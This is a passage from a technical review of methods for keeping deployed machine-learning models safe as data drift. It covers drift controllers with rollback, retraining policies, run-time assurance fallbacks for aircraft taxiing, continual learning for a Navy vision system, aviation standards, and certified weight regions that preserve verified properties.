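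The bound rises slowly because most of the 1,024 slides in the window still come from the familiar hospitals. It reaches 20% only when 224 of them are from the new hospital, which happens at about step 274 because of the label delay. The controller then sends uncertain slides to a pathologist and rolls back to the earlier version of the model. That version wasn't trained on the new stain either, so the bound stays too high, and the controller retrains the model at the next step.

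Suppose the retrained model is wrong on 9% of slides from all the hospitals. The controller can run it immediately on the recent slides it already has labels for, without waiting for 1,024 new labelled slides. The bound falls to about 14%, and normal operation resumes.

If retraining had failed, the controller would have rolled back again after 400 steps, discarding the retrained model unless the operator had made it the new safe version.

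### The reported tests

Lamaakal and colleagues tested Drift2Act on three image streams. Camelyon17 contains images of lymph-node tissue from several hospitals, and DomainNet shows the same kinds of objects in photographs, paintings and sketches. The synthetic stream adds artificial drift to CIFAR images. All the methods used the same signals. Each cell gives the number of steps with error above the target, the steps needed to recover, and the total cost.

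| Method | Camelyon17 | DomainNet | Synthetic stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise alarms only | 46 / 210 / 3.2 | 63 / 260 / 4.1 | 52 / 185 / 2.6 |
| Adapt at every step | 3 / 74 / 58.0 | 6 / 110 / 64.0 | 4 / 66 / 52.0 |
| Retrain on a schedule | 9 / 96 / 41.5 | 14 / 132 / 45.0 | 10 / 92 / 36.0 |
| Hand off uncertain cases only | 14 / 160 / 9.8 | 27 / 205 / 12.4 | 19 / 148 / 8.6 |
| Drift2Act without the bound | 7 / 98 / 18.7 | 11 / 141 / 22.5 | 8 / 84 / 16.8 |
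| Drift2Act | 0 / 62 / 24.6 | 1 / 88 / 29.8 | 0 / 58 / 21.2 |

On these figures, Drift2Act was the safest method and the fastest to recover, at about half the cost of constant adaptation or scheduled retraining. On Camelyon17, detection took 20 steps with the bound and 19 without it, so the bound did not speed up detection. It helped after detection, when the controller stopped relying on a model it could not show to be safe. Replacing the beliefs about drift with a single score raised unsafe steps on Camelyon17 from 0 to 4.

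However, the figures conflict with the paper's definitions. Recovery time is the number of steps from the start of drift until the error is back at or below the target, so a recovery of 62 steps implies at least 62 unsafe steps. The table gives none for that row, and all the other rows have the same problem.

The reported costs are also inconsistent. Scheduled retraining ran every 1,200 steps and cost 12 units each time, so its total cost of 41.5 units on Camelyon17 suggests about three retrainings and a stream of at least 3,600 steps. Adapting at every step of that stream, at one unit per step, should have cost at least 3,600 units, but the reported cost is 58. The ranking of the methods may still be right, but the size of Drift2Act's advantage needs an independent test.

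### What the bound guarantees

The proof starts from a result that assumes the losses share one constant average, which drift seems to rule out. An appendix deals with this by treating each window as a separate, fixed population with its own average. The controller draws a fresh random sample from each window, and the bound has its own small share of the 5% chance of failure. The proof therefore holds however much the average changes between windows.

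This protection makes the margin large. With 64 labels, the most the controller requests at one step, the margin is 31 points at the first step and 45 points at the thousandth. Even if the model were right on all 64 cases, the bound would exceed the 20% target. At step 1,000, the controller would need about 370 labels to bring the bound below the target if the model made no errors on the sampled cases, and about 1,630 if it got 10% of them wrong. A tighter formula in the appendix, for sampling without repeats, reduces the 1,630 to about 615 of the 1,024 cases in the window.

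A controller that followed the printed formula with samples of 64 would therefore hand off cases at every step. The reported rate of unnecessary interventions on Camelyon17 was only 10%, so the experiments probably used a different bound or combined labels from many steps. Even the combined labels may have been too few, because the total cost of 24.6 units would cover at most 492 labels if it all went to labeling.

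The bound also covers only the average error in a past window. In the example with the new hospital, the bound was correct at every step, yet for more than 250 steps the controller treated the model as safe while it was wrong on 40% of incoming slides. With a shorter window the controller would respond sooner, but the margin depends on the number of labels, so the operator would have to label a larger share of the cases to keep the same margin.

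If retraining uses labelled cases that are still in the window, the new model may do better on them than on new ones, so the operator should keep some of the randomly chosen labels out of training.

The guarantee also assumes that the model makes no predictions while the bound is too high, but the hand-off action removes only selected cases. Lamaakal and colleagues derive a separate bound on the error rate among the cases the model keeps. They divide an upper bound on the share of all cases that the model keeps and gets wrong by a lower bound on the share it keeps. This requires two margins, so it needs still more labels.

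### When retraining is worth its cost

The simplest retraining rule, from *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026), is to retrain when the probability of a real shift exceeds the cost of an unnecessary retraining divided by the cost of keeping an outdated model. If these costs are 12 and 40 units, the threshold is 30%. The rule is exact if retraining costs the same whether or not the data have shifted and removes the whole loss when they have.

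The harm from waiting depends on future errors, which the operator has to forecast. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) therefore combines the cost of retraining with the model's expected performance over a chosen period. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) uses a contextual bandit, a program that learns from experience which action works best in each situation. The bandit chooses between waiting and further training when labels arrive late, and it reportedly did better than a fixed schedule that acted equally often.

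Fixed schedules are nevertheless hard to beat. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, compared them with two other policies, one that retrains when recent error passes a threshold and one that retrains when a drift detector raises an alarm. The comparison covered 3,933 runs on artificial data, network traffic and loan records. Each policy could retrain only 5, 10 or 20 times, and the old model stayed in service while the new one trained.

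For models that did not learn between retrainings, the schedule was better than the evidence-based policies under sudden and gradual drift, by about 9 to 16 percentage points of accuracy on the artificial data. The error-threshold policy often used up its retrainings on random fluctuations before the drift began, and the drift detector missed gradual drift. The evidence-based policies did better only when old conditions kept returning. When the model also learned from every new case, no policy was better than never retraining by a practically significant margin. Dasari used a linear model and assumed that labels arrived immediately, which would not be true on the hospital ward.

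*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) tested a controller closer to Drift2Act, with labels that arrived 800 cases late. The controller retrains only if a detector has signalled drift, enough labels are available and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. If a detector has signalled drift but either of the other conditions is not met, it alerts a person. After retraining, it gives the new model a fifth of the cases, then all of them, and rolls back if the new model does clearly worse than the old one or the input data appear corrupted.

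The researchers predicted that this controller would never do meaningfully worse than simpler policies, but it often did. They scored each policy on 13 data streams by its number of correct predictions minus the penalties for all its actions. When the penalty for a retraining equalled that for one wrong prediction, the best policy on every stream was either to retrain on a schedule or to retrain whenever a detector signalled drift. On one stream of insect-sensor data, scheduled retraining scored about 246,000, the controller 201,000 and an unchanged model 78,000.

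Caution became more worthwhile as the penalty for retraining increased. When one retraining counted as much as 100 wrong predictions, the controller did better than detector-triggered retraining on five streams and scheduled retraining on six. On four streams, it did better than both methods, and better than leaving the model unchanged, over some range of penalties.

Rollback contributed little. At the lower price, removing the trial period, and therefore the option to roll back, improved the result on 11 of the 13 streams. A trial delays good replacements as well as bad ones. With the standard settings, waiting for labels took about 2,700 cases and the two trial stages took another 3,700. The researchers designed one stream, with corrupted inputs, to show the value of rollback. The controller did roll back on that stream, but it still did worse than the policies that simply retrained.

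These results support frequent retraining where it needs few resources and the data are trustworthy. Neither Dasari nor Sadeghian and colleagues simulated attackers who poison the training data, and neither counted negative flips as a separate harm. An operator who faces either problem has more reason to test a replacement before releasing it, even if testing lowers average accuracy.

### A particle detector that wears out

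Rollback cannot help in some systems because the old conditions will not return. CMS, an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, uses a trigger to decide which particle collisions to record. Radiation gradually damages the detector, so the machine-learning models planned for the trigger will receive worse data over time, and any collisions they wrongly reject are lost.

In *Deployment of ML in Changing Environments* (2024), Barbone, Brown and colleagues studied a small neural network that checks whether the trigger has found the true collision point. They trained it on simulated data from an undamaged detector, then simulated a loss of sensitivity and the failure of 1%, 5% and 10% of the detector's strips. They compared leaving the network unchanged, training it further on each new level of damage, and doing the same while replaying stored examples from earlier conditions. They did not test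 retraining from scratch.

The table shows how often each network ranked a randomly chosen false collision point above a randomly chosen true one. Each rate is 1 minus the reported area under the ROC curve.

| Training | Undamaged detector | Reduced sensitivity | Also 5% of strips lost | Also 10% of strips lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.9% | 7.8% | 10.9% | 11.0% |
| Further training | 2.5% | 6.6% | 7.5% | 9.4% |
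| Further training with replay | 1.5% | 1.4% | 2.1% | 1.6% |

Rolling back to the original network would have restored the 11.0% error rate on the most damaged detector. Further training alone reduced that error only slightly and made the network forget some of what it had learned about the undamaged detector. Replay reduced the error on damaged data far more and prevented some of the forgetting. The results come from simulated data with known answers and fairly small test samples. The researchers did not check whether replay helped because of the older examples or because the network trained on more data.

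The CMS timetable also limits which repairs are possible. Barbone and colleagues suggest small updates between fills (the periods when one set of beams circulates) and complete retraining during the long year-end stops. The small updates would need a steady supply of labelled collisions, either from detailed later analysis or from a separate system that records unfiltered data.

When conditions change within a fill, operators can adjust how the trigger uses a model's output without changing the model. The controller in *Towards a Self-Driving Trigger at the LHC* (2026) continuously re-estimates how many collisions the trigger accepts, and it moves the acceptance thresholds as beam conditions change. The researchers tested it on real collision data, but at a rate far below the 40 million beam crossings per second that a working trigger must handle.

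## Aircraft and ship systems that fall back on a checked alternative

Drift2Act needed labels and hundreds of cases before it acted, but an aircraft steering towards the edge of a runway may leave only seconds to respond. Engineers handle such cases with run-time assurance, also called the Simplex architecture. A learned component stays in control only while a simpler, verified controller could still keep the aircraft safe. A monitor continually checks this condition, and a switch hands control to the verified controller before the condition fails.

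Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues on upgrading control systems safely while they run. The idea is attractive for neural networks because they fit badly into the usual rules for aircraft software. Under the DO-178C standard, developers show that a program does what its requirements state and nothing else. Cofer (2020), in *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems*, points out that nothing in a learned component's code can be traced to a requirement, so the component may behave in ways that nobody intended.

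### Why the proof can leave out the learned component

A state is recoverable if the fallback controller would keep the aircraft safe after taking over in that state. At each check, the monitor computes every state the aircraft could reach before the next check, whatever the learned component commands. If all of them are recoverable, the learned component keeps control. Otherwise, the fallback takes over immediately, while the aircraft is still in a recoverable state. An aircraft that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays safe for as long as the system runs.

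Engineers have to prove that the monitor calculates correctly, that the switch acts in time and that the fallback works from every state the monitor classifies as recoverable. The resulting proof certificate covers the whole system. It doesn't depend on how the learned controller computes its commands, so it remains valid when the operator retrains or replaces that controller. If the new controller is worse, for whatever reason, the fallback takes over more often, which makes the aircraft less useful but no less safe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the purpose is to limit the learned controller's authority without trying to verify the controller itself.

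Some fallbacks are also too complicated to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof with checks during operation. For example, a taxiing system could plan a complete braking manoeuvre before each steering command and accept the command only if the manoeuvre would still end safely. If the check failed, the system would carry out the last manoeuvre that had passed. Mehmood and colleagues prove that their architecture is safe. In one case study, it prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though the neural networks controlling them occasionally issued unsafe commands.

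### The latest safe moment to switch

When the fallback is to brake, the latest safe moment to switch depends on the stopping distance:

stopping distance = v·t + v²/(2a).

Here v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes take effect, and a is the deceleration. An aircraft taxiing at 10 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, travels 5 metres before the brakes take effect and another 25 metres while braking.

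Suppose the aircraft is heading 5 degrees away from the direction of the runway, so it moves about 2.6 metres sideways over those 30 metres. If it must stay within 10 metres of the centreline, and the monitor's measurement could be wrong by 1 metre, the monitor has to switch when the measured distance reaches 10 − 1 − 2.6 = 6.4 metres. A monitor that switched only at a reading of 10 metres would stop the aircraft between 1.6 and 3.6 metres beyond the limit, depending on the measurement error.

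If the aircraft slows to 5 metres per second, it needs only 8.75 metres to stop and moves about 0.8 metres sideways, so the monitor can wait until 8.2 metres.

This calculation assumes that the aircraft keeps its heading, but a real monitor would have to allow for the sharpest turn the network could command before the brakes act. It also assumes good braking, so the proof, though correct, would not apply on a slippery runway. If the deceleration were halved, the aircraft would move 4.8 metres sideways after the switch at 6.4 metres and stop about 11.2 metres from the centreline.

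An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its fallback has to be another manoeuvre, such as a pull-up to avoid the ground. The time available can be very short. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes an F-16 whose student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds, losing more than 900 feet on average for each second of delay.

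### Taxiing with a badly trained network

Darren Cofer and colleagues at Collins Aerospace applied run-time assurance to a network that uses camera images to estimate an aircraft's position relative to the centreline and so guides the steering. They built the demonstration on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, according to Assured Autonomy, the US defence research programme that helped fund the work. The system had to keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway and avoid unnecessary stops on the runway.

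Safety here is a looser requirement than good steering. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), a separate study of a Boeing taxiing network, Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. A safety monitor that halted the aircraft whenever it left that strip would cause many needless stops.

Cofer's system estimates the distance from the centreline in three other ways, using conventional algorithms that engineers can verify.

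| Monitor | How it estimates the distance | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the velocities that GPS reports | By default |
| Computer vision | Finds the centreline by edge and pattern detection | When GPS is unavailable or less accurate |
| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations | When both of the others are unavailable |

A selector picks the monitor with the highest confidence. A contingency manager then chooses a normal, slow or halt command based on the aircraft's current position and where it would stop if it braked now, as in the calculation above. The slow command shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, which avoids some full stops. Another monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the network's training data, which helps determine when to resume normal taxiing.

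The team automatically generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, along with proofs that both programs meet their specifications. Neither these proofs nor the checks that the system's parts fit together cover the network.

The team deliberately used badly trained networks to test the system. One, trained only on morning images, had to steer at 16:00, and another, trained only on afternoon images, had to steer at noon. The monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe in both cases. In the second, it commanded the aircraft to slow or halt based on the aircraft's predicted position.

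The change of light is a covariate shift, but the monitors can handle it without a drift detector because they measure the right answer independently and almost at once. In the hospital ward, the same information took 14 days to arrive. However, a few staged runs with obviously poor networks cannot show how often the system would miss a subtler fault or halt an aircraft for no reason.

### Monitors that fail together, and tasks without a fallback

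The three taxiing monitors are less independent than they look. Like the network, the computer-vision monitor relies on images of the runway, so low sun or fog could cause errors in both at the same time. The system also uses the computer-vision estimate to correct the GPS position, and the inertial monitor starts from the best estimate of the other two monitors. If the computer-vision program mistook another painted line for the centreline, its error could spread to the GPS and inertial monitors.

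A network and its monitor can fail together much more often when their failures share a cause. Suppose the network loses the centreline on 1 taxi run in 1,000 and the monitor fails equally often. If the causes are unrelated, both fail on about one run in a million. If glare causes half of the network's failures and makes the monitor fail each time, both fail on at least one run in 2,000.

The inertial monitor works without a view of the runway or a satellite signal, but its errors grow quickly. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² in measured acceleration becomes a position error of 2 metres after 20 seconds and 18 metres after a minute. The monitor can therefore cover a short gap in the other measurements, after which the only safe choice is to stop.

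Cofer asks whether engineers can always build a monitor and a fallback that are easier to verify than the learned component. They could for taxiing, because GPS measures position and an aircraft on the ground can brake. His team's next problem, collision avoidance, was harder. The fallback was a second avoidance program, and the goal was to keep aircraft apart under certain assumptions about how other traffic behaves. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a later flight test by Cofer and colleagues of a collision-avoidance network with run-time assurance.

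Many learned systems have no checked alternative to fall back on. Developers usually train a network to recognise objects because no simpler program does it well, so there is rarely a verified program to take over. The system can hand over to a person or shut down, but neither helps if the task has to continue and nobody can do it in time. Switching to a fallback also requires a measurable definition of safety. A monitor can check an aircraft's distance from the edge of a runway, but when a model predicts a hospital patient's risk of death, no instrument on the ward can check at the time whether the prediction is right.

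### A ship's classifier that retrains itself

Run-time assurance limits the harm a poor model can do, but it doesn't improve the model. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) describes a framework designed for the US Navy that also retrains the model during use. The framework is intended for a vision system that automatically tracks activity on the decks of aircraft carriers and amphibious assault ships.

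The framework uses an ensemble of small image classifiers trained on different data. Each gives an answer and several trust scores, including the gap between its two most likely classes and the distance from the new image to the closest one in its training data. A manager, also a neural network, weights the answers by these scores. If it rates no classifier as trustworthy enough, it requests retraining.

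Live images have no labels, so the performance monitor cannot measure accuracy directly. It compares the trust scores with set requirements and runs a stored test set to detect forgetting. It can notify users, start retraining or shut the system down.

Each classifier has a fixed set of weights and a second set that continues to learn. The second set replaces the first only if it meets the safety and performance standards and the first does not. The operator can also allow a replacement whenever the second set performs better. A human supervisor must approve each replacement unless the operator has turned off this requirement.

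Goodman and colleagues tested parts of the framework on small images of handwritten digits, rotated by different angles to simulate drift. To detect unfamiliar images, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images, on digits rotated within one range of angles. Its rebuilding error was higher for images outside that range and tended to grow with their distance from it.

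Unfamiliar images did not always reduce accuracy. A classifier trained on digits rotated by up to 10 degrees was 100% accurate on digits rotated by 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22% accurate at 90 to 120 degrees. An alarm triggered by any angle outside the training range would have been a false alarm at 10 to 20 degrees. The classifier had learned from only 80 images, so its perfect score on 1,000 test images at those angles suggests that the test was very easy.

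The retraining tests started with classifiers trained on images rotated by up to 20 degrees. Retraining made no significant difference when the images changed quickly. When they changed slowly, retraining that quickly added new images to the training data improved accuracy and kept the system usable well beyond 20 degrees. In this slow-change test, the monitor raised an alarm between timesteps 50 and 60 for both the version that added images slowly and the version that did not retrain.

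The pace probably matters because the system labels new images itself and then trains on them. If each group of images resembles the last, most of those labels are right, and the classifiers can adapt gradually. After a large jump, they may learn from their own mistakes. The evidence is thin, though. Goodman and colleagues averaged only three runs of each test, and the paces they describe overlap, with the angle rising by 10 degrees per step in the fast test and by 5 to 20 in the slow one.

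The framework also lacks the independent check that protects the taxiing aircraft. Its trust scores come from the same images as the classifiers' answers, and often from the classifiers themselves, so a confident mistake could pass the monitor and then enter the training data. Apart from shutting down, its only alternatives are other learned models. A planned "certifier" would simulate future data and predict how long the system will keep meeting its requirements, but the researchers have not tested it yet. Even if it works, its forecast would not be a proof certificate, because it would depend on how well the simulated data match the actual future data.

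### What aviation rules allow for learning in service

The standards body ASTM International first published a standard for run-time assurance in 2017. The second edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), offers run-time assurance as an alternative to showing at the design stage that each component is sound. As Nagarajan and colleagues explain, the monitor, switch and fallback must meet the level of assurance that the learned component's task requires. At least one monitor and one fallback must also work in every condition in which the learned component operates. If neither exists for taxiing in fog, for example, the designer has to develop them or forbid it.

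ASTM says that this edition of the standard allows developers to upgrade the unassured component after initial certification with as few changes to the approval as possible. One of the standard's examples is an autopilot that continues to learn in flight. If the autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, a recovery function takes over. The pilot can also disengage the autopilot or take the controls. Developers who follow the standard still need an aviation authority to approve the aircraft or its operation.

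The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has not yet finished its rules for AI. In November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, a second proposal planned for 2026 would add this general framework to the regulations for particular areas of aviation.

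EASA's guidance is expanding faster than its proposed rules. A draft that EASA (2026) released in June adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and covers operations with no person present. In a paper for a conference in September 2026, EASA still described both the draft and NPA 2025-07 as proposals. The paper suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect and manage data drift and declining performance after deployment. It also lists model updates among the changes that can affect an AI system, but neither allows nor forbids learning in service. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that EASA sets objectives without specifying the tools or processes for meeting them.

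## Updating a verified network without losing the proof

The proof for the taxiing aircraft remained valid after retraining because it did not depend on the neural network. When there is no fallback, engineers need a proof about the network itself, and that proof covers only one set of weights. Retraining changes the weights, so the old proof no longer applies, even if the property still holds.

### How interval bounds prove a property

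Interval bounds replace each number in a network's calculation with a range that is certain to contain it. Take a tiny network with one input x and two hidden neurons:

a = max(0, 2x − 1), b = max(0, x + 1), output = a − b.

Suppose the specification requires the output to be at most 1 for every x between 1 and 2. Over that range, a lies between 1 and 3, and b lies between 2 and 3. The output is therefore at most 3 − 2 = 1, which proves the property for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

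The bound is higher than the true maximum of 0, because a reaches 3 only when x is 2 and b falls to 2 only when x is 1. With these ranges alone, a verifier could not prove that the output stays at or below 0.5, although it does. Splitting the input range in half is enough to prove it, because the output is at most 2 − 2 = 0 for x between 1 and 1.5, and at most 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 for x between 1.5 and 2. This method is called branch and bound. In larger networks, verifiers often split on whether a neuron is active instead of on the input, and the number of cases can grow very quickly.

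If retraining changes the 2 in the first neuron to 3, the output at x = 2 becomes 5 − 3 = 2, and both properties are false. The old proof does not show this, because every step used the old weight.

### Certified continual learning

*Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (Pham and Sun, 2024) proposes storing the ranges with the network as a proof certificate. Each layer's ranges imply those of the next layer, and the last layer's ranges imply the property. Another party can therefore check the certificate one layer at a time without verifying the whole network again.

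The method uses the certificates to guide retraining. It generates 5 or 10 inputs covered by each certificate, labels them with the old network and adds them to the new training data. During training, it also penalises neurons that leave their certified ranges on inputs the certificate covers. Neither step guarantees that the certificates will still hold, so the method then checks them. If one has failed, it tries to verify the property from scratch, and if that fails, it adjusts the network.

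The adjustment, called clipping, shifts a neuron's bias, the constant added to its weighted inputs. Suppose a neuron's certified range is 0 to 4. After retraining, its weighted inputs sum to between 1 and 4 and its bias is 0.5, so it can reach 4.5. Any bias from −1 to 0 would bring it back into range, and the method picks the midpoint, −0.5. If the sum ranged from 0 to 5, no bias would work. The method would then calculate how far it can widen the certified range without losing the property.

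Pham and Sun tested this on four kinds of small network, the largest with fewer than 4,600 neurons:

- 42 collision-avoidance networks for aircraft (ACAS Xu), which in certain encounters must never report "no conflict".
- A network for handwritten digits (MNIST), which must keep its label for each of 25 test images when any pixel values change by up to 0.01.
- A network for small photographs (CIFAR-10), with the same requirement for changes of up to 0.001.
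- A network that predicts from census data whether someone earns over $50,000, which must give 10 people the same answer if only a sensitive feature such as gender changes.

Each cell in the table gives the number of properties that survived retraining, followed by the accuracy afterwards.

| Networks | Properties at the start | Ordinary retraining | Certified continual learning | Ordinary, with 20% of the old data | Certified, with 20% of the old data |
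|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 42 | 37 / 89.3% | 42 / 89.4% | 42 / 90.8% | 42 / 90.7% |
| Digits | 25 | 0 / 46.9% | 25 / 74.7% | 23 / 93.0% | 25 / 93.2% |
| Photographs | 25 | 0 / 37.0% | 25 / 33.0% | 4 / 46.8% | 25 / 39.8% |
| Income | 10 | 10 / 81.9% | 10 / 82.6% | 10 / 84.1% | 10 / 84.1% |

The method kept every property and added at most 31 seconds to a training run of about seven and a half minutes. On the photographs, however, keeping all 25 properties instead of 4 lowered accuracy by 7 points when some old data were available.

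The generated inputs alone preserved 101 of the 102 properties. Only one collision-avoidance network needed clipping, and its accuracy fell from 86.2% to 85.2%. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how well clipping would work if a developer had to use it often.

A second experiment shows that a network can keep all its certificates and still forget much of what it learned. Pham and Sun trained a network on the digits 0 and 1, certified it on 25 images of those digits, and retrained it four times, adding two new digits each time. All 25 certificates still held at the end, but the network's accuracy was 34.2%, and it recognised none of the digits from 2 to 7. The certificates covered only small changes to the 25 images, and nothing protected the digits learned in between. When retraining included a fifth of the old data, accuracy was 89.5%.

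The method also can't guarantee in advance that a property will survive an update. It discards any certificate it can't restore and proves only that the remaining ones are valid. A developer who loses an essential property this way has to start again.

### A region of safe weights

In *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025), Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues at Imperial College London and EPFL first compute a region of weights in which every model meets the specification, then keep all later training inside it.

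They call the region a locally invariant domain. Let θ be the network's current weights, and let φ score how badly a model does on a case, for example 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A connected region T that contains θ is a locally invariant domain if

average of φ(θ′, x, y) ≤ δ for every θ′ in T,

where the average is over the old task's data and δ is the highest acceptable value, such as 10% error.

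For example, a model with a single weight θ outputs θx, which must stay at or below 3 for x between 1 and 2. For a positive θ, the largest output is 2θ, so every θ up to 1.5 is safe. If the current weight is 1.2 and new training data would push it to 1.8, the output could reach 3.6, so the method limits the weight to 1.5.

A region that contains only the current weights also meets the definition, but it rules out any update. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore look for the largest region:

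maximise the size of T, subject to the average of φ(θ′, x, y) ≤ δ for every θ′ in T.

No practical method solves this for regions of arbitrary shape, so the paper restricts T to simple shapes. The simplest is a box, which gives each weight its own lower and upper limit. Suppose a model has two weights, both currently 1, and is safe as long as they add up to no more than 3. A box might allow each weight to rise to 1.5. That box excludes the safe pair 2.5 and 0.5, because a box cannot raise one weight's limit when the other weight falls. A zonotope, a symmetrical shape with slanted sides, can represent some of these trade-offs but needs more computation. The paper works out its method in detail for boxes.

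To test a box, the method uses interval bounds with ranges for the weights instead of the inputs. This requires at most about four times the computation of an ordinary prediction. The search then maximises

size of the box + λ × (δ − bound on the average of φ over the box).

The method alternates between adjusting the box's limits and adjusting λ, the penalty for exceeding δ. This search needs smooth functions, so it uses the probability the model assigns to the right answer instead of accuracy. The method then computes the final certificate from actual accuracy, so an error in the search can make the box smaller than necessary but cannot produce a false proof.

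The largest box was not the most useful. As the search continued, it kept widening the allowed ranges for weights that hardly affected the output, while the important weights stayed almost fixed. The researchers therefore save several boxes during the search and certify each one.

### Keeping later updates inside the region

Projection moves an updated set of weights to the nearest point in the region. For a box, this means moving each weight that is out of range to its nearest limit, as in the change from 1.8 to 1.5. The guarantee holds for any training algorithm and any new data, including data an attacker has poisoned, but it covers only what φ measures. If φ is the average error on clean cases, an attacker can still insert a backdoor that leaves this average intact.

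When a model learns several tasks, its weights must stay in the intersection of the tasks' regions. If the first task allows a weight to lie between 0.2 and 1.5 and the second between 0.9 and 2.0, the weight must stay between 0.9 and 1.5. This intersection can only shrink as tasks accumulate, which limits further learning. A developer who has kept some old data can instead compute a new region around the current weights that meets all the specifications, which often leaves more room to learn.

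The specification covers every case of the old task, but the developer can test only a sample. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore require the error on held-out cases to be below δ by at least the margin from Hoeffding's inequality. For 1,000 cases and a 5% risk of being wrong, that margin is 3.9 percentage points, so a guarantee of 90% accuracy requires every model in the box to reach at least 93.9% on the sample. The resulting guarantee combines a proof about every set of weights in the box with a statistical bound on how well the sample represents the task.

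The margin is valid only if the sample wasn't used to choose the box. The algorithm as printed doesn't meet this condition, because the step that computes the region receives the same data that trained the model. A developer who wants the full guarantee should certify the finished boxes on fresh cases. If they save ten boxes and may use any of them, they also have to divide the 5% risk among the ten, which raises the margin to 5.1 points.

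### What the guarantee costs in accuracy

The main comparison is with InterContiNet, an earlier method from *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022). It also keeps the weights in a box, and each new task's box must fit inside the last. It first trains the model at the centre of the box. It then starts with the largest box that fits and shrinks it until every model inside reaches a chosen share of the trained model's accuracy. For example, if the model is 95.3% accurate on the first task and the share is 95%, no later model can fall below about 90.5% on that task's training data.

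The researchers compared InterContiNet with methods that only discourage forgetting. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to weights that were important for earlier tasks, and Learning without Forgetting (LwF) trains the new model to give outputs similar to the old one's. Each test divided ten classes into five pairs, which the network learned one after another. In the easiest version, the network is told which pair an image comes from. In the next, it only sorts images into two groups, and in the hardest, it chooses among all ten classes. The table gives average accuracy over all five tasks after the network has learned the last one.

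| Test | EWC | LwF | InterContiNet | Training on everything at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, pair known | 97.0% | 97.0% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Digits, two groups | 76.9% | 82.8% | 77.8% | 99.0% |
| Digits, ten classes | 18.9% | 49.4% | 40.7% | 98.5% |
| Photographs, pair known | 67.3% | 93.0% | 72.6% | 93.1% |
| Photographs, two groups | 70.3% | 77.0% | 69.5% | 90.5% |
| Photographs, ten classes | 11.8% | 13.9% | 19.1% | 82.7% |

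InterContiNet's guarantee against forgetting did not make it perform much worse than the other methods, and it sometimes performed better. But in the hardest tests, all the methods performed far worse than a network trained on all the data at once. A developer who still has the old data would usually do better to retrain on the old and new data together and verify the result.

In similar tests by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, their method was competitive with EWC and LwF when the network classified digits into all ten classes. When it sorted them into odd and even, average accuracy was again competitive, and the network retained the first task better. Access to 15,000 old images improved both results substantially. The researchers report that InterContiNet's boxes tended to collapse until the network could hardly learn. On two tasks with digits, their method took 43 seconds, compared with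 70 for InterContiNet and 16 for ordinary training.

On photographs, they trained a standard network, ResNet18, then froze everything except the final classifier. When the photographs were sorted into two broad groups, their method was consistently more accurate than the alternatives. Its guaranteed accuracy was lower than the accuracy the other methods achieved, which is normal for a worst-case bound. With all ten classes, every method did badly, although theirs preserved much more of its performance on the first task.

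A separate test on digits shows how tightly the region can restrict learning. The network again had to choose among all the classes, and when confined to an ordinary box it reached only 20% accuracy on its second task. Freezing the 5% of weights that mattered most to the first task before searching for the box raised this to 39%. Accuracy reached 73% when a sample of the second task's data was used instead to choose which 17.5% of the weights to leave free, with the rest frozen. The results varied widely between runs. The method can therefore work much better when the developer roughly knows what the next update will involve.

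In the language tests, the researchers used existing language models to turn each text into a list of numbers and trained only a linear classifier on those numbers. They trained classifiers to recognise hate speech in one collection of online comments, computed safe regions, and updated the classifiers on five other collections. In a second test, they took a classifier trained on English reviews and updated it on reviews in other languages. The regions guaranteed a substantial part of the original accuracy, and accuracy on the new data was often close to or above that of an EWC baseline. However, each comparison used one language model for the baseline and several for the new method, so some of the differences may come from the choice of language model.

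The language models themselves did not change, and the proof covers only the last layer. This avoids the main weakness of interval bounds, which become looser with every layer. In a deep network, small ranges in the early layers become very wide at the output, so the search leaves the early layers almost no room to change.

### Safe regions for an agent that acts

*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies locally invariant domains to reinforcement learning. The method lists every situation in which at least one action is unsafe, then computes a box of weights within which the trained program's preferred action is safe in every listed situation. The test worlds are small enough to list in full, so the proof needs no statistical margin.

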